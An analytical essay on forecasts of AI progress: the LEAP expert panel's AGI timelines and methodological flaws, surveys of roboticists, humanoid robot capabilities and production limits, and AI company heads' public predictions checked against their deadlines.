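Murphy and colleagues reported the forecast for work hours against a different starting level from the one respondents saw. Respondents saw 2%, taken from an early version of a study of AI use at work. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the published results use the midpoint, 4.1%. An expert who answered 18% was therefore predicting a ninefold increase, but the published comparison shows an increase of just over four times. If the questionnaire had shown 4.1%, many experts would probably have given a higher answer. The public, whose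 median forecast was 10%, also saw the 2% starting level.

Experts also expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. They were not asked about causes, so the lower forecast may reflect concerns other than AI, such as a recession.

The panel forecast AI's overall importance using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as the printing press. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. Panelists divided 100% among the levels according to how likely they thought AI was to be at each one in 2040.

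In the summer of 2025, the experts gave an average probability of 63% to level 8 or above and 32% to level 9 or above. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports averages of 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which add up to 70% for level 8 or above and 35% for level 9 or above.

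Because LEAP is a panel, the institute could also compare only the people who answered both times, which rules out a change in respondents as the cause. Among these experts, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed (7.18 to 7.25). The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

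The shift is real but modest. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. The rise in the average is the net result of many individual changes in both directions. Averaging the levels also treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to the printing press, and there is no particular reason to think it is.

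The panel may still have expected too little progress. Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and concluded that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

### When the panel expects AGI

The spring 2026 survey also asked about AGI, defined as a system on sale that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the institute's summary instead gives the standard as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which would be harder to meet.

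Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. They then forecast the year, assuming that this would happen. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But it applies only if the panel recognises AGI before 2100, and the median expert saw a 20% chance that it won't. To get an overall probability, the dates have to be multiplied by 80%:

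| Year | Probability, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives a year of about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80% but had a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is again 40%.

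These results are only approximate, because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. Take three experts:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Chance by 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 54% |

The medians of the first two columns of percentages are 80% and 50%, as in the real survey, and their product is 40%. But the median of the three overall probabilities is 48%. Much of the difference comes from Expert C, who thinks that AGI will come soon or not at all. With other answers, the error could go in the other direction. The institute could remove the error by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

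LEAP's even-odds year of about 2057 is a decade later than the 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. Part of the explanation may be that LEAP requires a product that people can buy and a panel majority that agrees it qualifies, while ESPAI asked only what would be feasible. If experts take five years to agree that a system qualifies, LEAP's date will be five years later than the system's arrival. The surveys also combined answers differently, since ESPAI averaged whole curves, so the comparison doesn't show that experts became more sceptical after 2023.

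### Doubt within each expert and disagreement between them

Because panelists give quantiles on many questions, the analysts can compare how unsure each expert is with how far the experts disagree. They fit a curve to each person's quantiles and pool the curves into one distribution. They then split its variance, a standard measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' central forecasts

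Suppose two experts forecast the share of work that AI will assist. One expects 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so each expert's own variance is 100. The central forecasts are both 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

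The panel's actual results are close to this example. Across all the questions that allow the calculation, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to the experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. If the experts all agreed on the same central forecast without becoming any surer, the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%, since the square root of 0.49 is 0.7.

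Disagreement between experts accounts for more of the variance in work-hours forecasts for later years. The pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030, while the share of the variance due to experts' own uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. Experts were less sure about 2030 than about 2025, but the differences between their central forecasts grew even faster than their uncertainty. They also disagreed strongly about medicine. When asked what share of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter said 10% or less and another quarter said at least 50%.

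The exact split depends on the curves that the analysts fitted. Three quantiles give little information about how likely a forecaster thinks extreme outcomes are, so the tails of each curve are partly guesswork. A pool of well-calibrated forecasts is also not itself well calibrated, so the pooled forecast is more useful as a description of the panel's opinions than as a prediction.

### Reasons for expecting fast or slow progress

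In their written reasons, many experts start from the same events but draw different conclusions. One wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another found the last three years' progress "qualitatively immense" and thought five more years could bring highly autonomous systems. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while another saw a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI".

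Those who expect fast progress point to the amount of money and talent going into AI and argue that AI differs from earlier inventions because it adds to intelligence itself. One compared it with the Industrial Revolution, which raised material output, and suggested that AI could do the same for services by turning electricity into thought. Another argument is that AI may speed up its own development. If better models make AI researchers more productive, those researchers will build better models sooner, and the cycle could repeat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the institute designed its fourth wave to get forecasts about this mechanism.

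Those who expect slow progress offer several kinds of reasons:

- Major systems take longer than four or five years to change, whatever the technology can do.
- Developers may run out of good training data.
- Company leaders have been wrong before. One expert mentioned a forecast by the head of Anthropic about how soon AI would write 90% of code, and another recalled Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars.
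- Speeding up one part of a process puts more pressure on the parts that AI can't do.

The last point, about bottlenecks, matters because speeding up one stage of a process doesn't shorten the others. If a drug takes two years in the laboratory and eight in clinical trials, using AI to make the laboratory work ten times faster reduces the total from ten years to 8.2. Making it a thousand times faster would still leave a total of about eight years. One panelist thought the economy could contain thousands or even millions of such bottlenecks, most of which would become visible only when everything around them sped up.

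The argument for delay depends on AI being unable to do the slow part. One expert who argued for delay accepted this and wrote that the barriers would hold until strong AGI exists, which this expert did not expect by 2030. The two sides could therefore agree about the bottlenecks and still give very different dates, depending on whether they expect AI to overcome them. The experts' reasons are less helpful for deciding who is right, since people may write down a good argument for a forecast they reached in some other way.

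### The question about "rapid progress"

One question in the first wave described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant. Respondents estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

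The institute's working paper first reported these figures as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

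The blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. The best forecast of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share who would choose it anyway if it did not. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, but also expects 20% to choose "rapid" in any other case. Her best answer is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%, well above the probability she actually believes.

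The same formula can be run backwards to find what someone who answered 23% might have believed:

| Panelists choosing "rapid" if it happens | Panelists choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

A forecaster who answers 23% could therefore think rapid progress very unlikely or give it a better than one-in-three chance. The answer equals the forecaster's own probability of rapid progress if they expect the panel to be unanimous and correct. Otherwise, the two match only by coincidence.

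The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored this question by the squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving the average of the possible outcomes. If it had used the absolute error instead, the forecaster in the example should have said 20%, because she sees a 77% chance that exactly that share will choose "rapid". Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, especially since the three scenarios and their instructions filled three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

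If most panelists made the same mistake of giving their own probability of rapid progress, the original report was roughly right by accident. Nobody knows how many did, so the 23% has no clear meaning.

The institute defended the design as a way to score forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario has come true, but the panel's votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that asking about other people's views is useful when a forecaster is stubborn, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still sensibly predict what everyone else will say. titotal agreed that scorable questions are useful but replied that a single number cannot separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. titotal proposed asking for the probability directly, without scoring it, and then adding a scored question about the panel. This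 would take a little more of the panelists' time and seems clearly better.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the paper's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. That is fair for most of the findings, and titotal agreed that the criticism concerned one question out of 18. But that question was one of only a handful about AI progress in general, and the institute had featured its result in the announcement. The AGI question from 2026 is easier to interpret because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, though the answers still depend on beliefs about the panel as well as beliefs about AI.

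Bouchard's first objection was that the "slow" scenario is already ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also make a three-minute song that listeners judge as good as a major label's, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional human help. Forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. A panelist who expected AI to stall had no matching option. Calling the lowest of the three options "slow" may also have led others to treat substantial progress as the minimum.

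One of the paper's authors answered that panelists only had to say which scenario would match *best*, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some respondents had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author added that covering every possibility would require many more scenarios and a longer survey. These replies answer the complaint about missing options but not the one about anchoring, because only an experiment with differently worded scenarios could show how much the descriptions affected the answers.

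Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. Progress since then has weakened part of that objection, though not the part about household robots. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by May 2026 an Anthropic model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours with 80% success, so succeeding at half of all eight-hour jobs no longer looks ambitious.

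The scenarios are still in use. In the ninth wave, on risks, and the tenth, on benefits, panelists assumed slow or rapid progress and then forecast other outcomes. This avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities, since panelists don't have to say how likely each scenario is. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and the survey on benefits both compare rapid progress with a slow scenario in which AI still advances well beyond its 2025 level. The results don't show how either scenario differs from a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025.

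## What roboticists and robot makers expect

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, found that roboticists gave almost the same dates as other AI researchers, even though roboticists see every day how much trouble machines have with physical work.

### A comparison from 2017

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, ran the survey in January and February 2017. Walsh sent questionnaires to fellows of a robotics society and to authors at a leading robotics conference until at least 100 people had replied, and received 101 replies. Another 200 respondents had published at one of two selective AI conferences. The comparison group was 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site where academics write, who took part after reading an article about a poker-playing program.

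The survey used Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition of HLMI (most professions, at the level of a typical human). These were the median answers:

| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The roboticists put the 50% date four years later than the AI researchers did, but the 10% date two years earlier. Both groups were far more cautious than the readers. The two dates after 2100 are less reliable, because the form offered only "after 2100" and "never" beyond that year, and the paper doesn't explain how Walsh turned those answers into years.

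Walsh also asked which jobs were at risk of automation. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that automation threatened 47% of US employment within two decades. Participants in a small workshop classified 70 occupations by hand, marking 37 as at risk, and Frey and Osborne then trained a program to extend the classification to 702. Walsh's respondents classified the same 70. The average roboticist marked 29.0 as at risk, the average AI researcher 31.1 and the average reader 36.5.

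The gap of 2.1 occupations between roboticists and AI researchers could easily be chance (p = 0.096), but that doesn't prove that the groups agree. With samples of this size, the results are compatible with a gap of anywhere from zero to four or five occupations, but not a much larger one.

Walsh had suspected that Müller and Bostrom's dates were early because so many of their respondents came from a conference on AGI. The results fit that suspicion. Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 is almost the same as the readers' 2039 and more than 20 years earlier than either expert group's.

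The respondents answered in 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT was released and before robot makers adopted the methods behind it. Their answers show how the two professions compared at the time, but they are weak evidence of what roboticists believe today.

### Driverless taxis

LEAP has no separate group of roboticists, but its panelists forecast what machines will do in the physical world. The Forecasting Research Institute lists robotics among the subjects of the survey waves before spring 2026, though its account of the spring wave includes no robotics results. The first waves, in 2025, included a question on driverless taxis.

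Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Murphy and colleagues report each group's forecast for 2030. The last two columns of this table show what those forecasts imply if the share grows at a steady rate for six years.

| Group | Median share in 2030 | Growth per year | Implied share in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
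| Experts | 20% | 2.0 times | 1.1% |
| Public | 12% | 1.9 times | 1.0% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 1.8 times | 0.8% |

The experts' figure for 2030 is two and a half times the superforecasters', though all three groups expected the share to nearly double every year. A count of current trips could show that growth had stalled, but it could hardly distinguish the experts' forecast from the superforecasters', because the two imply current shares only 0.3 percentage points apart.

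### Dates from people who sell robots

Investors long avoided robotics. Modar Alaoui, a venture capitalist who founded a summit on humanoid robots, called the field complicated, capital-intensive and "boring, honestly" (O'Brien, 2025). The success of chatbots made investors more interested, and company heads now give much earlier dates for humanoids than Walsh's experts would have accepted.

*Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, lists several forecasts. Elon Musk has said that Tesla could start selling its Optimus robot to the public by the end of 2027, for as little as $20,000. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability within the year. His forecast is about to prove wrong by a wide margin, since less than four weeks of the year remain and the best robots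 still fail at most tasks they have not practised.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if development moves slowly, according to International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026). Two months later, in TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’*, he expected a breakthrough in one to two years. These forecasts can both be right, because a breakthrough could leave most of the engineering still to do. ChatGPT was a striking demonstration, but it arrived years before AI could do a day's office work. The August remark deserves extra weight because Unitree had just listed its shares in Shanghai, which gave Wang a commercial reason to sound more confident.

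Other people in the field doubt that the companies know how to make humanoid robots useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, told MIT Technology Review that it is easy to build a robot that looks like a person but far harder to build one that moves like one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said at Davos in January that no humanoid company has any idea how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. Speakers in a session at the same meeting were more hopeful. According to the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026), they thought the hardest technical breakthroughs had already happened, though they said home robots needed further advances.

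Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, makes a different objection, about the speed of adoption. He argues that technologies such as domestic electricity and container shipping reshaped the economy only after more than 50 years of continuous use at scale. If he is right, even a highly capable humanoid robot in 2028 would leave most physical work unchanged for decades.

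### Learning from video, and what video leaves out

The optimists' case begins with a new kind of robot software called a vision-language-action model. The Robot Report (2026) describes Google DeepMind's version, Gemini Robotics, which turns what the robot sees and the instructions it receives into commands for its motors. Developers usually build such a model in three steps:

1. They start with a model that has already learned from a huge number of images and texts.
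2. They train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks, often with a person controlling the arms.
3. They fine-tune it on further demonstrations of the particular job.

Roboticists hope that broad training will let a robot handle tasks it was never shown, much as a chatbot can answer a question that appears nowhere in its training data. Some evidence supports this. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with specialists, each trained on a single task, over 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The broad model did as well or better on nearly every task, according to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the state of robotics in 2026. The startup Physical Intelligence reported that a later model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it had not learned to do. The model did not fully succeed, but a robot that had only memorised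 its training would probably not have come close.

Optimists also expect a feedback loop in which cheaper hardware puts more robots to work, data from those robots trains better models, and better models increase robot sales. Hardware costs are falling. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the parts of a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), which also displays odds on related questions, showed a 45% chance in October 2025 that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000 would go on sale before 2030. By July 2026, the 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* had raised the chance to 74%.

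Price may not be the main obstacle, however. The Norwegian startup 1X already rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month. If it did four hours of useful work a day, that would come to about $4 an hour, far less than a cleaner costs in any rich country. Many families would rent one at that price if it could do the work.

Sceptics mostly point to a shortage of data. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* says the speed of progress depends partly on whether developers can get enough high-quality training data. The internet supplied chatbots with trillions of words for almost nothing, but it has no comparable store of robot movements. Physical Intelligence trained one of its best-known models on data from about 104 homes. Ordinary video is plentiful, but it doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes or how a key feels when it catches in a lock.

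The lack of touch data is a handicap, but robots may be able to manage without it. Physical Intelligence's robot has put a key into a lock and turned it without any force sensing. But it lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. GESDA's *Robotic hardware*, part of a Swiss foundation's survey of emerging science, expects better touch sensing to make dexterous robots common in shops, warehouses and factories within about five years, and expects humanoids to take over within ten.

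The sceptics disagree about the remedy. If the problem is a lack of data, putting thousands of robots to work will eventually supply it, and progress could speed up suddenly. But Hurst calls the belief that more data will solve the problem fundamentally flawed, and LeCun argues that the methods that worked for language don't work for robotics. On their view, collecting more recordings from a large fleet would not produce a robot that can cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

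### What robots can do reliably

Epoch AI's review helps test these arguments because it covers success rates, speed and whether a robot can cope with new places and objects, rather than relying on short promotional videos. The reviewers rated 14 tasks.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
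| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |

All three navigation tasks have reached real use, but only one of the eleven tasks that mainly involve handling objects has. An error of ten centimetres can be harmless when a robot crosses a room, but it makes a robot hand miss a glass. Warehouse picking is the exception because companies can arrange the building around the machine. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items from storage pods at close to human speed, in an area that people don't enter, and requests help when it gets stuck.

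Reliability drops quickly as the objects become more varied. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins over 24 hours, with a success rate of 99.4% and no human help. Physical Intelligence reports a success rate of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder clothes such as jeans. Its robots averaged about 52% on challenges that included the lock and key.

A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will still often make a mistake during a long task. If cleaning a kitchen takes ten steps, the robot will finish without a mistake only 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). At 99% per step, the figure is 90%. A robot that notices a mistake can try again, unless the mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a plate or burning the dinner.

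Slowness matters less. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person, but they can work through the night. A robot that takes two and a half times as long and runs for 20 hours does as much as a person in an eight-hour shift. In a home, few people would mind if the laundry took all afternoon.

Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to use a skill on new objects and in new places without retraining. Most companies have shown a robot doing one task in one setting after practice on exactly that task. The best exceptions are in laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never seen. This evidence favours the optimists' method, since a robot that learned only by memorising could not have done this, but laundry and tidying are two of the easier household jobs. No robot has attempted a complete pasta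 dish or salad to the review's standard, which also requires learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

The ratings are based largely on what companies have chosen to show, so they may overstate what the robots can do. They will also go out of date quickly. By December 2026, Amazon was running a robot model with 62 billion parameters on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

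Some forecasters expect robots to manage the harder tasks soon. The 19 people who answered Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* put the date in August 2030. At the time of Epoch AI's review, no robot had tried the whole job. Robots had plugged cables into easily reached sockets, sometimes with a 100% success rate, but not inside a cramped case where they can't see well. Four years may be enough to close that gap, and anyone will be able to check whether it was.

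### How fast factories could build them

Manufacturing capable robots in large numbers would take time, even with unlimited money. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, also for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They have little confidence in the trend because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity rather than for work.

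Factories and reducers limit how fast production can expand. A factory takes six to nine months to build in China when everything goes well and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an old car plant is quicker. Reducers are the gear units in each joint that trade a motor's speed for strength. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and a typical humanoid needs six, so robot makers could build only 500,000 humanoids a year even if they bought all the reducers. Cameras, batteries and most other parts are plentiful.

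Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They conclude that by the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They find 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

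The banks' forecasts are compatible with those limits. Bank of America expects companies to ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030. JPMorgan expects American production to reach 300,000 to 400,000 by 2030 and perhaps 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). Bank of America's near-term forecast of 90,000 shipments in 2026 looks shakier. According to Counterpoint Research figures that HumanoidMegaHub published on 5 December, companies shipped about 16,000 in the third quarter and just over 38,000 in the first nine months. To reach 90,000, they would have to ship more than three times as many in the fourth quarter as in the third.

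Even so, shipments in nine months were more than double Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025, so the market is growing very fast by ordinary standards. The work the robots do is less impressive, since theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the third-quarter growth. A robot that greets visitors collects little of the data needed to teach another robot to wash dishes, which weakens the virtuous circle that optimists expect.

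The numbers are also small compared with the workforce. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Rivière points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. If each robot replaced one worker, and American factories made 400,000 a year, replacing seven million people would take more than 17 years. At 1.5 million a year, it would take less than five. A robot that worked day and night could replace more than one person, but it would also wear out and need replacing.

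### Why physical work needs its own forecasts

The delay between a first success and widespread use is likely to be longer for physical work than for office work, even if the first successes come at the same time. A company can offer a better model for office work to millions of customers within days, but it has to build and deliver each robot and make sure that it doesn't hurt anybody.

Forecasters who expect fast progress in software don't necessarily expect it in robotics. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. But their forecast for driverless taxis was less than half the experts' figure. They had made the taxi forecast the previous summer and became more optimistic about AI in between, so timing may explain part of the contrast.

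Forecasts may also err in opposite directions. Moving every forecast earlier to correct for the underestimates Todd found would have made Huang's forecast for humanoids even worse. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks such machines always take longer than people expect. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he put the chance of AI that can sustain itself without people within 20 years at less than 10%. In the same conversation, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years.

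A single date for human-level AI hides these differences. Someone who expects software to replace all office workers by 2035 and robots to replace plumbers by 2060 would have to answer 2060 to ESPAI's question about HLMI, but could answer 2035 to LEAP's question about AGI. A reader who overlooked the definitions would mistake the 25-year gap for a disagreement.

The two kinds of forecast are still connected. Robot makers already use general-purpose language models to plan tasks and track progress, and Wang expects a future OpenAI model to power the breakthrough in robotics. Very capable AI might also design better reducers or run the factories. Denain and Rivière leave out this possibility and assume that human engineers and managers remain in charge throughout. They think robots that can build other robots would shorten their timelines, but only after the first few waves of production.

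## Forecasts made in public by the heads of AI companies

Like robot makers, the heads of AI companies forecast the success of what they sell. Murphy and colleagues summarise the heads of leading AI companies as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and report that most of the LEAP panel rejects such early dates.

Unlike survey respondents, who all answer a question set by the organisers, company heads choose the subject, definition and timing of their forecasts, and can stay silent when a forecast would be awkward. They also seldom give probabilities, preferring words such as "probably" and "could". If one of them says unemployment could reach 20%, a rate of 5% doesn't prove them wrong.

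Company heads have the same inside knowledge and financial interest as their staff, and also have to persuade investors, recruits and customers that AI will have enormous effects.

### Five forecasts and their deadlines

| Who | Forecast | When and where | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI will exceed the intelligence of any single human | December 2024, post on X | End of 2025 |
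| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things | January 2025, essay on export controls | 2026 or 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Unemployment could reach 10% to 20% | May 2025, Axios interview | One to five years, so by May 2030 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI will probably arrive during the current US presidential term | January 2025, Bloomberg interview | January 2029 |
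| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI is five to ten years away | August 2025 | August 2030 to August 2035 |

Only Musk's deadline has passed, and on any ordinary reading his forecast was wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI was still comparing its agents to research interns. People had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The forecast would be right if it meant only that a chatbot would know more facts than any one person, but that was already true when Musk made it.

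Amodei's first forecast has another year to run, and its wording allows opposite verdicts today. Almost nobody can write the code that serves an AI model to its users, so an agent that succeeds at a quarter of such coding tasks is already better at them than almost all humans, but far worse than the engineers who do the work. If "almost all things" includes plumbing and cooking, the state of robotics makes the forecast look very unlikely to come true by the end of 2027. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", which is a weaker claim than the original.

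Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months is narrower and so easier to judge. A LEAP panelist later cited it as a reason for doubting company leaders. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. "Most" may be less than 90%, and those companies were the most likely to adopt the tools early. The forecast was therefore too early, but a survey respondent who expected programmers to keep writing their own code for another decade was further off.

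About 170 million Americans were working or looking for work in 2025, and a little over 4% of them were unemployed. The forecast unemployment rate of 10% to 20% would put about 10 million to 27 million more people out of work. LEAP's median expert, by contrast, expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by the end of 2030. The two forecasts probably can't both be right, so this is one of the few direct tests of a company head against the panel, though it won't be complete until 2030.

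Altman's forecast depends on which definition of AGI he means. The standard in OpenAI's charter would make AGI hard to claim early, because so much economically valuable work is physical. Hassabis is the most cautious of the four, and his range begins after the others' dates for human-level AI.

In a January 2026 essay, discussed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from the point where one generation builds the next on its own. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he also expected the critical period for building "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to fall within the next several years, a looser window than 2026 or 2027.

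### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has set unusually specific targets. In autumn 2025 it announced that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared that the company had met the first goal. The paper defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

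As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI was judging its own work against a standard it had written. The definition also includes no minimum success rate, so a system could qualify whether it completed one in ten such tasks or nine in ten.

OpenAI published more figures in November, in a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) subtitled *The jagged frontier*. These are the main results from both:

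| Measure | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time per day of human work | 3.1 eight-hour days | Mid-August |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600, then $2,400 | Mid-August, then October |
| Unaided success on tasks that take a person two to four hours | 23%, then 46% | March, then October |
| Success at monitoring training runs | 79% | October |
| Success at writing code that serves models | 25% | October |

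The first figure measures how long AI agents run, not how much research they produce. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output for every day that a human researcher works. But three agents left running for a working day would give roughly the same figure whether they found something important or got nowhere.

Success rates are more informative, though researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% could mean the agents improved, researchers learned what the agents are good at, or both. A success rate below half can still save time. If a researcher hands over a three-hour task and needs 20 minutes to check the result, a 46% success rate saves an average of 0.46 × 180 − 20, or about 63 minutes, provided that failures add no work beyond the checking.

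Whether OpenAI met its goal is debatable. In October its agents, working without help, still failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, and the definition refers to tasks of a few days. But the definition also allows for human direction, which interns receive too. The agents had become useful research assistants, and sceptics who expected no such assistants by September were wrong. However, the goal was very hard to miss because it had no stated success rate.

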